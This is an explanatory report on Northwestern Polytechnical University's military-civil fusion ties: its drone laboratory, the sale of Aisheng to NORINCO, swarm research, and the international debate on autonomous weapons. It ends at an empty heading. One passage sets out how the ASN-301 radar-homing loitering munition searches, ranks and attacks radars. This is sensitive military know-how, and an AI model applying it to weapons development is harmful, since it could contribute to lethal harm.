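# Northwestern Polytechnical University and military-civil fusion in China's drone and AI sector

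## The university, its ministry and military-civil fusion

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU, 西北工业大学) is a public university in Xi'an, in north-western China, that specialises in aviation, spaceflight and marine engineering. It is one of seven universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, that answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also oversees the country's defence industry. Chinese military drones began partly in NPU's workshops. The drone maker Aisheng, which the state arms group NORINCO has controlled since December 2023, grew out of an NPU institute. The United States requires a licence for exports to the university. Much of what NPU does is ordinary engineering education, but some of it is weapons work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It is difficult for outsiders to tell how much of NPU's work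 is for weapons, and which parts.

China Daily's *Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2019), an official profile, dates the university's founding to October 1938 in Hanzhong, in southern Shaanxi province, and its move to Xi'an to 1956. Those dates leave out some mergers. The 1938 institute brought together engineering schools that had fled west from the Japanese invasion. In 1957 it merged with an aeronautics institute that had moved to Xi'an from Nanjing a year earlier to form NPU. In 1970 NPU absorbed the aeronautical engineering department of the PLA's Military Engineering Institute in Harbin.

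NPU is a large, mostly engineering university. According to its annual report on undergraduate teaching, *2023-2024学年本科教学质量报告* (2024), it has more than 39,000 full-time students and over 2,600 full-time teachers. Of its 17,495 undergraduates, 14,286 study engineering, compared with 172 in law and 124 in art. In 2024 it fast-tracked a new degree in low-altitude technology and engineering, a field that includes drones and light aircraft.

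### Why an industry ministry runs a university

Only 75 Chinese universities report to the Ministry of Education. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a paper for Harvard's Kennedy School, traces the practice of placing universities under other ministries to the 1950s, when the new People's Republic copied the Soviet system of higher education. That system had comprehensive universities, industrial universities and specialised colleges, and it placed specialised schools under the ministry for their field. The agriculture, health and finance ministries each had their own universities.

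In 1961 seven schools, including NPU, came under a state commission for defence science and industry, known in English as COSTIND. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a telecommunications college in Chengdu have since left the group, and Harbin Engineering University and Nanjing University of Science and Technology have joined. The other five members are NPU, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

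By the early 1980s China was moving away from the Soviet model, and in 1999 the State Council, the country's cabinet, decided that most universities should stop reporting to ministries other than the Ministry of Education. It allowed some exceptions. The foreign ministry still has China Foreign Affairs University, and the national women's federation has China Women's University. The Seven Sons were also exceptions and stayed with COSTIND until 2008, when the government created MIIT and gave it many of the commission's responsibilities, including the seven universities.

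NPU's tie to an industry ministry dates from the planned economy, several decades before the policies that now make foreign governments nervous about it, but the tie is still more than a formality.

English-language accounts often misidentify the body that oversees the Seven Sons. Several Western sources have placed the universities directly under the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), an agency under MIIT that manages the defence industry and describes supplying the army as its top priority. Murphy went through the Chinese primary sources and found only one that supported this; the rest put the universities under MIIT itself. He adds that one deputy minister oversees SASTIND and a different one deals with universities.

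A school under SASTIND would be purely a defence establishment. MIIT also regulates telephone networks, software and electronics, which leaves more room for civilian work. But SASTIND announced in 2016 that it concentrates its support for higher education on the Seven Sons, which it called "military engineering universities". Murphy judges its involvement substantial, although he could not establish what the support consists of.

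### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's strategy of sharing technology, people and production between the civilian and military sectors to strengthen both. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, Joske (2019) traces the strategy to policies that go back to the founding of the People's Republic. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a national strategy and took charge of the Party commission that runs it. Other countries also draw on universities and private firms for their armed forces, but Joske quotes the scholar Lorand Laskai, who thinks the Chinese effort goes further than the American one and is more ambitious in scale.

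A 2018 policy document on China's programme to build world-class universities directed them to integrate into "the military–civil fusion system" and to move technology in both directions between military and civilian users. The official wording has since changed. When the Party's Central Committee set out the 2026–2030 five-year plan in October 2025, it called for strengthening China's "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which covers many of the same aims. Searching recent documents only for the older term may therefore make the policy seem to have faded more than it has. NPU is more direct, listing service to the defence industry among the basic purposes of its degree programmes.

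The military-civil fusion strategy probably changed NPU less than it changed other universities. Its most visible product in higher education is the "joint construction" agreement, under which SASTIND helps another agency to run a university and pays for defence laboratories and defence-related fields of study there. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities. Of these agreements, 57 dated from the five years before his study, and at least 38 from 2016 alone. The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article on a later expansion of the same database, reports that dozens of leading universities have since deepened their research partnerships with state arms makers.

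NPU already belonged to the ministry that contains SASTIND, and it had run a national defence laboratory for drones since 2001. Fusion policy gave Tsinghua and Peking University a weaker form of the defence ties that NPU has had since 1961.

Wang and Zhang (2022), cited by Murphy, found that joint patents between the Seven Sons and defence companies rose steadily, especially after 2010. But Chinese patenting of every kind grew over those years, so the rise is hard to attribute to the military-civil fusion strategy alone.

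### Money, appointments and guidance

MIIT's budget lists the Seven Sons among 70 "second-tier" units that the ministry funds. Murphy gives no figure for this funding but assumes it is significant because of the ministry's size and importance. NPU reported total education funding of 3.68 billion yuan for 2023 and a regular education appropriation from the state budget of 1.05 billion, while undergraduate tuition brought in only about 176 million. The income rules that NPU (2025) issued in March of that year also permit subsidies from higher authorities, payments from affiliated units and returns on investments. Earnings from university companies would presumably appear under the last two. None of these categories separates civilian money from military money.

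Research budgets would be more informative. Joske estimated that about half of the Seven Sons' research spending goes to defence, and he gave figures of 52 per cent for Harbin Institute of Technology in 2018 and roughly 60 per cent for Beihang. NPU's share could well be similar, but that is a guess based on the other universities in the group.

The evidence on appointments is firmer. Murphy found that MIIT either decides who will serve as party secretary, president and vice president at these schools, or attends the meeting that announces the decision. In 2018, for example, the ministry's Party committee confirmed two vice presidents at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics after they completed their probation.

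NPU's 2014 yearbook records examples of its routine contact with MIIT. On 14 January a deputy director of the ministry's science and technology department visited to look into the university's innovation work, with an official from the high-technology department of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. On 5 June the university's Party committee met with a delegation from MIIT's personnel and education department about the appointment of new cadres, and all the university's leaders attended.

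Both entries are unremarkable, since a ministry that owns a university will inspect it and take an interest in who runs it. The education ministry presumably does the same with its 75 universities. The entries show that MIIT actively supervises the university, but not whether anyone from the ministry asked for a particular weapon or line of research.

### Graduates and advisers

People may be the most important thing that NPU supplies to the defence sector, and here there are numbers, which are easy to misread. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined employment data for 2019 from 45 elite Chinese universities. In CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* they found that state-owned defence companies had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of these universities, and that three quarters of the recruits came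 from the Seven Sons. (An early version of the study had the seven under SASTIND; CSET corrected this to MIIT in March 2024.)

CSET's three-quarters figure is the share of defence companies' recruits who came from the Seven Sons, not the share of Seven Sons graduates who went to work for defence companies. Three quarters of the 6,000 recruits is 4,500 people. Using the universities' own employment reports for 2017 and 2018, Joske found that more than 10,000 Seven Sons graduates a year entered the defence research sector, just under 30 per cent of those who took jobs. That implies some 34,000 employed graduates a year, of whom CSET's 4,500 would be about 13 per cent.

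The two studies' figures also differ from each other by a factor of two, probably because CSET counted only direct hires by state defence companies, while Joske counted all graduates the universities recorded as joining the "defence system". Both found that employers in the sector most want graduates with advanced degrees. Joske found that up to half of the PhD graduates joined it.

NPU appears to stand above the average of the seven. By its own account, more than 40 per cent of its graduates entering work have gone into defence for several years running. This figure calls for some caution because NPU decides what counts as defence and treats a high figure as an achievement, steering graduates towards defence institutes being one of its declared aims. In the same document, NPU reports that over 70 per cent of bachelor's graduates went to "key fields" such as defence, industry and communications.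 That category includes civilian work such as mobile networks, so it is useless as a measure of military employment. More than 70 per cent of the 2024 bachelor's class went on to further study, so any figure for undergraduates in jobs describes a minority of them.

NPU starts preparing students for defence work well before they graduate. It draws topics for student projects from major defence research programmes, publishes textbooks with what it calls national defence characteristics, and has a scheme to support 10,000 students in placements at defence institutes and at universities abroad. Its teaching philosophy is built around the chief designer, the engineer who leads a major aircraft or weapons programme, and one of the four strengths it wants in students is a sense of mission in "forging swords for the country". NPU says its alumni make up more than half of the chief and deputy chief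 designers of China's major aviation programmes. It also says it is the only university to have won, twice in succession, a joint award for major contributions from the Party's Central Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

Tang Changhong, an NPU alumnus, exemplifies such a career. He led the design of the Y-20, the air force's large transport aircraft, at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft group. In 2024 he returned to lecture in NPU's political education course, as did the chief designers of the Z-20 helicopter and of an early-warning aircraft. State television covered the series on its main evening news.

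A guest lecture on its own is a weak tie to the armed forces, but a seat on a military committee is a stronger one because the academic who holds it advises the military. Joske found that hundreds of scientists from the Seven Sons sit on PLA expert advisory committees, and that some serve in projects such as fighter jets and aircraft carriers. He also cites a Chinese estimate that more than half of the academics at the seven universities have worked on defence projects. If that is roughly right, defence work is a normal part of an academic career there. Many staff have still never done any, and a foreign co-author cannot use the estimate to determine whether a particular colleague has.

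### What open sources can show

Most of what outsiders know about these ties comes from Chinese documents on the open web, such as university press releases and yearbooks, company registries and procurement notices. These records are good evidence of who owns a firm, who won a contract or who visited whom, but much poorer evidence of what a project achieved, and they omit almost all classified work. All of the Seven Sons are accredited for research on top-secret weapons, so the work of greatest military interest is also the least likely to reach a journal. Laboratory names can also mislead. Joske found that many defence laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their English titles, and a national defence science and technology key laboratory often becomes a "national key laboratory".

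## How research becomes drones: laboratories, companies and defence groups

Most university research on aircraft ends in a paper or a prototype, but some of NPU's has led to drones that the PLA buys. It did so through a laboratory that the university shares with military partners, agreements with state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and companies that its staff started. These ties vary in strength. Joint ownership of a company or laboratory binds both sides for years, and a contract obliges at least one side to deliver something. A "strategic cooperation agreement", the kind that Chinese universities announce most often, is mainly a promise to look for joint projects, and a visit may lead to nothing.

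### The drone laboratory

NPU's strongest research tie to the armed forces is the State Key Laboratory of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology, which appears to have succeeded the defence drone laboratory that NPU had run since 2001. The Chinese state designates and funds state key laboratories for work in priority fields. NPU built this one with AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter and the Wing Loong family of armed drones, and the PLA's Air Force Engineering University. The laboratory therefore brings together academics, the engineers who design aircraft for production and the service that would fly them. Investment in it has passed 300 million yuan.

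NPU researchers also write papers with numbered PLA units. The PLA gives its units five-digit cover numbers, which authors often list instead of the unit's real name. A shared paper is good evidence that academics and military personnel worked on the same problem, but weak evidence of what the military wanted from the work. The number could belong to a test range, a research institute or an operational unit, and an officer studying for a doctorate at NPU may simply list both affiliations.

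The Chengdu institute's part in the laboratory matters because NPU does not mass-produce large aircraft. If the laboratory developed a better method of flight control, the institute could use it in a Wing Loong without NPU signing a contract for that drone, and outsiders would probably never learn of it. However, the Wing Loong does not count as an NPU product just because the institute that designed it helped to build the laboratory.

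### Aircraft makers

In January 2024 NPU signed an agreement with AVIC's aircraft manufacturer in Chengdu, which builds the J-20, China's best-known fighter. NPU now has formal ties to both the jet's designer and its manufacturer, but the tie to the manufacturer is much looser. Agreements of this kind leave projects to later contracts, which would show whether this one led to any work.

The Future Aerospace Vehicle centre, also part of the AVIC relationship, has a figure of 630 million yuan, about twice that for the drone laboratory and about a sixth of NPU's total education funding for 2023. Money on this scale has to go into buildings, equipment and people, so it is stronger evidence of cooperation than a signing ceremony. However, it is funding for a research centre, not an order for aircraft. The centre's name doesn't show whether its work is on weapons, since "aerospace vehicle" in Chinese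 usage can also mean a reusable spaceplane.

Visits are far more common than either. In news headlines posted between 24 July and 26 August 2025, Northwestern Polytechnical University's aeronautics school reported trips to six AVIC establishments: the aircraft makers in Shaanxi, Shenyang and Harbin, the design institutes in Shenyang and Chengdu, and an aerodynamics institute in Harbin. It described the trips as research and outreach. Most of the hosts build or design military aircraft. The Chengdu institute is NPU's partner in the drone laboratory, so that trip was probably part of a working relationship. The others could have been about recruitment, student placements or joint research.

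The same page shows that the school also does a lot of civilian business. In July and August 2025 the school reported a council meeting of the research institute that NPU runs with COMAC, the state maker of airliners, and a deal with a Xi'an district government on the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. By the measure used here, the COMAC institute is a stronger tie than any of the six visits because it is a standing organisation run by a council.

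Student visits are the weakest tie of all, and the titles of reports about them can be misleading. *A Thousand Students Enter National Defense* (Li, 2025) describes a trip by nineteen graduate students to the 301st Institute, an aviation research body, on 4 July 2025. All the students were from the School of Management, and a deputy Party secretary and the school's employment supervisor went with them. The supervisor's presence suggests that the trip was partly about jobs, which fits with NPU's efforts to steer graduates towards defence employers. The trip need not have involved any transfer of technology.

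In a headline dated 16 August 2025, the aeronautics school reported that an NPU "bird" had appeared abroad in an international joint military exercise. The bird is presumably one of the flapping-wing drones that NPU researchers build to imitate real birds. Its appearance in an exercise is better evidence of military interest than visits are, but it could mean anything from a demonstration to regular service with a unit.

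### Shipbuilders and underwater vehicles

NPU's naval work gets less attention than its aircraft, although torpedoes and other underwater vehicles are among its long-standing specialities. Its researchers have built a soft-bodied submersible shaped like a manta ray, which they tested in the South China Sea in 2021 at depths of about 1,000 metres. A vehicle that swims by flapping is quiet and can glide for long distances on little power, which would make it useful for both marine biology and covert naval surveillance.

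NPU's clearest naval partnership is with the 716th Research Institute, which then belonged to the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC). Fan (2018), in *Northwestern Polytechnical University and CSSC 716 Research Institute Sign Strategic Cooperation Agreement*, reports that the two signed on 22 November 2017. The main agreement covers training, basic research, engineering and the application of results. Two further agreements set up joint centres, one for underwater equipment and one for marine unmanned systems. The dean of NPU's marine school signed for the first centre, and the executive vice dean of its Institute of Unmanned Systems Technology signed for the second. The deal is more specific than an ordinary strategic agreement because each centre had a named purpose and a senior academic who signed for it. Fan gives no budget, staff numbers or first project for either centre.

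The 716th Institute, also known as the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute (JARI), develops electronics and control systems for warships. An armed unmanned boat that CSIC showed as a model in 2018 is named JARI after the institute. The boat probably did not come from the new centre for marine unmanned systems, because CSIC showed the model within about a year of the agreement, and design work had almost certainly begun before NPU signed.

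Two errors make this partnership hard to trace. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, misprints the 716th Institute's number as 365, which is the number of NPU's own drone institute. A reader could conclude that NPU had signed an agreement with itself, or that a shipbuilder owned the drone institute. The English headline of NPU's announcement also names CSSC, while the text names CSIC. The two were rival groups until they merged in 2019 under the CSSC name, so the headline probably dates from a later translation. The merger brought the 716th Institute into CSSC, so CSSC is now nominally NPU's partner, but this does not show that the two centres are still active.

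### Aisheng, from institute to arms group

Aisheng is an example of the whole path from laboratory to production. People at NPU began flying small unmanned aircraft in 1958, and in 1984 the work gained a permanent base in the university's 365th Institute. In 1992 the institute's drone business became a company, Xi'an Aisheng Technology Group, whose aircraft carry the letters ASN. By 2018 the company had delivered thousands of drones.

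For most of that time the university handled research, design and manufacturing. An engineer could work on an airframe in the institute and see it go into production at a company with the same owner. Aisheng's best-known products, such as the ASN-206 and ASN-209, are small reconnaissance aircraft that launch from a truck with a rocket booster and land by parachute. They need no runway, so army units can use them close to the front to find targets and correct artillery fire. The company also makes the ASN-301, a loitering munition.

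In 2021 Aisheng became a limited company, which probably made a sale possible. Older Chinese state enterprises often had no shares to sell until they converted. The timing also fits a wider reform. In 2018 the State Council told universities to clean up their business holdings and give up companies that had little to do with teaching and research. Tsinghua University handed the large technology conglomerate it owned to the government of Sichuan province. The policy also made it awkward for NPU to keep a weapons factory, even one that fitted its mission well.

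NORINCO took control of Aisheng on 18 December 2023, so sources that still describe the company as NPU's subsidiary are out of date. New Aisheng drones are now NORINCO products with origins at NPU, and Aisheng's sales are no longer a measure of NPU's own arms business. Any shares NPU kept would still bring it dividends, which its 2025 rules allow for, but would not give it control.

The purchase of Aisheng gave NORINCO an experienced drone design team. NORINCO makes tanks, artillery and air-defence weapons, and *China North Industries Group Corporation Limited (Norinco Group)* (2019), an entry in a directory of centrally owned state companies, presents it as the army's main source of equipment. Drones that find targets for artillery are a natural addition. According to NORINCO's own brochure for graduate students, it is the only arms group that supplies the army, navy, air force, rocket force,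 information support force and police, which gives Aisheng access to customers that a university company would have had to approach one at a time. The purchase was small for NORINCO, which had 223,000 staff at the end of 2024 and assets of 578 billion yuan, while Aisheng has 657 staff.

NPU's gains from the sale are less clear. It gave up a business central to its reputation in drones, presumably for money or shares, and it no longer has to finance and manage a factory. It may also have gained a larger partner for its research, since NORINCO has good reason to keep using the people who trained Aisheng's engineers. If so, the sale affected the work of NPU's researchers less than it affected the ownership of the drones.

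Beihang University in Beijing went through nearly the same process a few months earlier. Its drone company makes the BZK-005, a long-range reconnaissance aircraft. When Beihang signed a strategic agreement with NORINCO in September 2022, Zhao Changlu, the university's Party secretary, promised to "precisely meet the development needs of the Group". The deal for the drone company followed about ten months later. Strategic agreements usually mean little, but sometimes one is the first public step towards a change of ownership. It is therefore reasonable to watch for contracts or share transfers following NPU's 2024 agreement in Chengdu, although a single precedent is not enough to conclude that it will lead to the same result.

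NPU, Beihang and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics did much of China's early work on drones. Within about half a year, NORINCO had made deals for the drone companies of two of these universities. The sales were so similar and so close together that they look more like policy than coincidence.

### The Xixian base

Before the sale, NPU had planned a much bigger drone business. Its industrial base in Xixian, a development zone between Xi'an and the neighbouring city of Xianyang, was to produce 1,000 drones and 1,500 engines a year. These figures are targets, though people sometimes quote them as actual output. Even a finished factory would not show that the base had met them.

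Aisheng's record gives some idea of how ambitious they were. Even if "thousands" of drones by 2018 meant just under 10,000, the company averaged fewer than 400 a year over its first 26 years. The base would have had to build more than two and a half times as many. Aisheng was surely making more drones in 2018 than in 1992, though, so the average probably understates its later output.

The staff numbers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. To meet the whole target themselves, Aisheng's 657 employees would have to average about one and a half drones and more than two engines each per year, on top of the company's design, testing and sales work. That is possible for simple target drones with many bought-in parts, but much less likely for reconnaissance aircraft with cameras, data links and ground stations. So the plan is good evidence that NPU and the local government wanted mass production,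 but it is not a reliable guide to how many drones the PLA received.

### Private firms or the state?

A university under one part of the central government sold control of Aisheng, a weapons maker, to an arms group under another part. Aisheng made military drones both before and after the sale. No civilian technology crossed into the military sector, because the technology had been military from the start. The sale therefore differs from the cases that Western discussion of military-civil fusion tends to focus on, in which the state draws private technology companies into military work. The directory entry on NORINCO nevertheless calls the group the "main force" for deepening civil-military integration, so in official usage the term covers a state arms maker that takes over a state university's company.

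The arms group NORINCO also does some of the work of a university. Its brochure advertises its own research academy, which awards master's and doctoral degrees in subjects such as weapons science, optical engineering and applied chemistry, and trains students at 14 institutes in Xi'an and other cities. Because NPU ran a drone factory for decades and NORINCO runs what amounts to a graduate school, Aisheng's move from NPU to NORINCO is better described as a reorganisation within the state system than as a merger of two separate sectors.

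Lyncon is closer to what the word "fusion" suggests. Duan Xiaojun founded the company in 2014 out of NPU's drone laboratory. The founder of a spin-off brings skills, contacts and sometimes a licence to use the university's inventions, but has to find customers and investors. Such a firm can move faster than a university institute and can also sell to civilian buyers. It is harder for outsiders to track, however. Two large state bodies have to record any change in Aisheng's ownership, while an engineer who leaves a laboratory to start a business may leave no trace beyond a company registration and an old staff list. Lyncon's origins do not make it part of NPU or show that NPU directs its work.

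Kewei is a partner of the university, not an offshoot of it. The two worked together on the LJ-1, a target drone that simulates enemy aircraft so that pilots and air-defence crews can practise against it. Joint work on an aircraft is stronger evidence of cooperation than a general agreement, because each side has to contribute to a working aircraft. Although a target drone is not itself a weapon, building one that can imitate a modern fighter would provide experience useful for unmanned combat aircraft, since both need a fast airframe and reliable automatic control.

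Neither company shows that private industry is at the centre of NPU's drone work. The laboratory's partners are a state design institute and a military university, the large agreements are with AVIC and the shipbuilders, and the main manufacturer now belongs to NORINCO. Private firms may matter more at other universities. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), on the latest update to its database of Chinese universities, reports a "vast expansion" of research centres for dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, often in partnership with leading technology companies. Many universities in the database came to defence work late and had no arms makers of their own to build on, whereas NPU had Aisheng and decades of work with the state aircraft industry before most of those technology companies existed.

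## Autonomy research and the debate on autonomous weapons

Drones vary in how much they can do without a pilot. Under remote control, a person steers the aircraft over a radio link and loses control if an enemy jams the link. In automatic flight, an autopilot holds height and heading and follows waypoints the crew loaded before take-off. With autonomous navigation, the aircraft plans its own route and can change it when it meets air defences or loses its satellite signal. The debate over autonomous weapons is mostly about autonomous choice of target, in which the aircraft selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike.

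Even some crude aircraft choose their own targets, while some very capable ones never attack anything. In a PLA Daily article of October 2026, Zhang Xiaoxue and Chen Zhihua describe reconnaissance drones that plan their routes, classify what they find and rank the threats without live remote control. A person can still decide whether to fire, but an officer who sees only the drone's ranked list may contribute little to that decision.

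NPU's drones cover most of this range. The ASN-301 chooses its own targets. The ASN-206 and ASN-209 fly by remote control or on preset routes, and artillery officers decide how to use the pictures they take. The LJ-1 flies automatically, but it is a target drone and has no targets to choose.

### The ASN-301

Zhou Zhou and Zhu Xiaoping of NPU's drone laboratory designed the ASN-301, a loitering munition that searches for radars and dives into them. A mock-up first appeared at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2017, as Dombe (2017) reported in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*. The defence news site Army Recognition reports that the weapon is also called the JWS-01 and Feilong 300A and attacks radars that transmit between 2 and 16 gigahertz.

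Zhu, one of the ASN-301's designers, is the lead author of *Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which explains how such weapons work and reviews drones of this type from eight countries. The paper names no Chinese model, so it describes the class rather than the ASN-301 itself.

Before launch, the crew loads a route, a search area and the characteristics of the target radars. A rocket booster launches the drone from a box on a truck. Satellite navigation, often combined with inertial sensors, guides it to the search area, where it circles until it detects a signal. When a radar switches on, the drone can dive at once, and if it detects several, it can attack the one with the highest priority first. Radar crews often switch off their radars when they realise they are under attack. If the drone is still high enough to pull out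 of its dive, it climbs back and resumes the search. If it is too low, it continues towards the radar's stored position. If no radar comes on before its time runs out, the drone flies a final route and destroys itself.

Zhu and colleagues rank suppressing the radar above destroying it, because a crew that knows such drones may be overhead for hours will be afraid to switch its radar on. This helps the attacking aircraft almost as much as destroying the radar would. They give the Israeli Harpy, the best-known weapon of the type, an endurance of about five hours. A truck usually carries six to nine launch boxes with one or two drones in each, so one truck could launch up to eighteen.

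The ASN-301 may be a copy of the Harpy, which Israel reportedly sold to China in the 1990s. Dombe called the two aircraft virtually identical, both with a delta wing and a rear propeller. Zhu and colleagues list specifications for seven anti-radiation drones, six of which have this layout, and trace the Harpy's own airframe to a German design called DAR. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The reported sale is a better reason to suspect copying, since it would have given Chinese engineers a Harpy to take apart. Neither the resemblance nor the sale shows where the ASN-301's seeker came from, and the seeker is probably the hardest part to copy.

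It is also unclear how widely the PLA uses the weapon. Army Recognition has reported its debut in PLA exercises and called it well suited to attacking the American AN/TPS-77 radar. That radar transmits below 2 gigahertz, outside the range the site gives for the seeker, so at least one of these claims is doubtful. A photograph of the ASN-301 illustrates Mandal's article *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise*, which covers a test by the Eastern Theater Command, the PLA command opposite Taiwan. The crew fired a munition from a canister on a six-wheeled truck, which is consistent with the ASN-301 but also with other Chinese weapons.

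Zhu and colleagues submitted the 2024 review in April of that year, four months after NORINCO took control of Aisheng. Zhu listed affiliations with both Aisheng and NPU's 365th Institute and gave a university email address, so at least one senior designer was still working for both the company and the university after the sale.

### Autonomy without modern AI

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that works as Zhu describes meets that definition, and the electronics needed to do this have existed since the 1980s. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025).

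With older anti-radiation missiles, a fighter crew finds and confirms a radar before firing, so a person has chosen the target even though the missile guides itself. A Harpy crew chooses an area and a type of radar and may not know which radar, if any, the drone will hit. With IAI's later Harop, an operator can use a data link to change the drone's course and target during the flight. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the Harpy an autonomous weapon system and classify the Harop as "human in the loop".

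A radar-homing drone such as the ASN-301 picks its individual target, but its operators decide what type of object it may attack. Some people therefore find it odd to class it with the "killer robots" of the treaty campaign. The operators' choice does reduce the risk, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. However, the operators cannot see what is beside the radar when the drone arrives several hours later, and some airport radars use frequencies within the ASN-301's range, so the remaining risk depends heavily on how well the seeker distinguishes between signals.

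Modern AI matters because it lets weapons attack more kinds of targets. A weapon can find a working radar by the signal it emits, but it has to recognise a parked truck or a soldier in a camera image. Mistakes are more likely with image recognition, and the victims are more often people.

### From papers to swarms

Zhou and Zhu have also worked on coordinated attacks by groups of drones. They co-wrote a 2019 paper on assigning targets in real time to different types of drones that have to strike simultaneously, and a 2022 paper on guiding several weapons to arrive at set times and angles. An air-defence battery can shoot down drones that arrive one after another more easily than drones that arrive together from several sides.

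In their review, Zhu and colleagues expect future seekers to use AI to recognise radars despite jamming and decoys. The guidance system would revise its target and route as new signals came in, and software would divide the targets among a swarm. The fuze would determine when to arm and detonate, leaving nearly every decision in the attack to software.

They are less enthusiastic about the state of the research. They write that there are plenty of articles on autonomous control and swarms, but that many engineering problems remain before anyone can use the results in this kind of weapon. Researchers usually test a method for allocating targets in simulation first, where they can assume that each drone's position is exact and that messages get through. In a war, a drone has to survive launch from a box after long storage, navigate while the enemy jams satellite signals, and tell a radar from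 a decoy, all with equipment cheap enough to throw away. An army also has to buy the drones in quantity and train crews to use them. Good simulation results don't resolve any of these problems, and real flight tests resolve only some.

Co-authorship gives some idea of who wants the research. Northwestern Polytechnical University's (NPU) page on Professor Fu Wenxing lists co-authors from 2008 to 2025. Seven give the drone laboratory as an affiliation, and others come from the Naval Aviation University, China's air-to-air missile institute and three numbered PLA units. One of the seven, Huang Hanqiao, lists NPU, the Air Force Engineering University and the laboratory the two share as affiliations. The network is clearly military, but a list of co-authors cannot show which papers, if any, led to equipment.

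Lyncon, the private company spun out of the laboratory, is closer to military use than the journal articles are, since its drone swarms have taken part in PLA exercises. But armies also use exercises to test equipment they never buy, and a swarm can fly in formation without choosing any targets.

The boldest Chinese claims about swarms come from outside NPU. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state defence electronics group, says that one person can control 96 of its drones. In a state television video quoted by Hosford (2026) in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, CETC engineers say that "even with zero signal" the drones can complete the mission together. Hosford finds their claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms have made similar ones, but those are also promotional and give it little support.

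*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, summarises a more sober article by CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute. The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature and able to reorganise themselves after losses or jamming. Swarms that mix aircraft with ground or sea vehicles still have trouble when an enemy disrupts their links, and small targets in cluttered surroundings are hard to identify. Tactics against an opponent who adapts are still at the research stage. The institute also complains of redundant projects and too much hype in the industry, and warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

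The figure of 96 drones per operator may well be true for identical drones on a planned mission, but "control" would realistically mean giving the swarm a task and perhaps calling it off. One person could not judge each target. If the operator had to approve every strike and took ten seconds over each, 96 drones would take sixteen minutes, too long for a simultaneous attack.

### What Washington and Beijing would restrict

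American policy allows autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding where and against what to use the weapon, so a Harpy-like drone could be approved.

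China has said that it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, Chinese diplomats listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention for their entire mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The 2022 paper contrasts these with "acceptable" systems, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them.

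Hardly any weapons would fall under the ban if it covered only those with all five features. The ASN-301 is lethal and, if it works as Zhu describes, flies its mission without help. But it homes on a particular kind of signal and does not learn, so China could support the ban it proposed and still keep the weapon.

China's swarm programme fits the definition less well. CETC's institute lists "autonomous learning and evolution" among the five abilities that a combat swarm needs, and calls fully autonomous evolution during operations a future frontier. A very similar ability is on the diplomats' list as a reason for a ban. The engineers' boast about "zero signal" is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because nobody can suspend a swarm that receives no messages.

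### Geneva and Shenzhen

States have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. By the middle of the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States and Russia were the main opponents.

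Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave a personal account of the conference in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), published by Inter Press Service. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates never formally adopted an agenda. After talks through the night, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The text avoids the word "negotiate", and Rauf said that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence.

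Press accounts of the deal differ considerably. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the conference chair said the 128 participating states would start drafting, while *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both are accurate. There will be a draft, but the states have not agreed that it will be binding, and any one of them can block it.

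The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention weapons, as Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

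The agreement that Bessent described might change little even if it were put in writing. A human is "involved" in an ASN-301 attack, since somebody loads the search area and launches the drone. A useful agreement would have to specify which decision the human must make and how much that person must know when making it.

### Would a treaty work?

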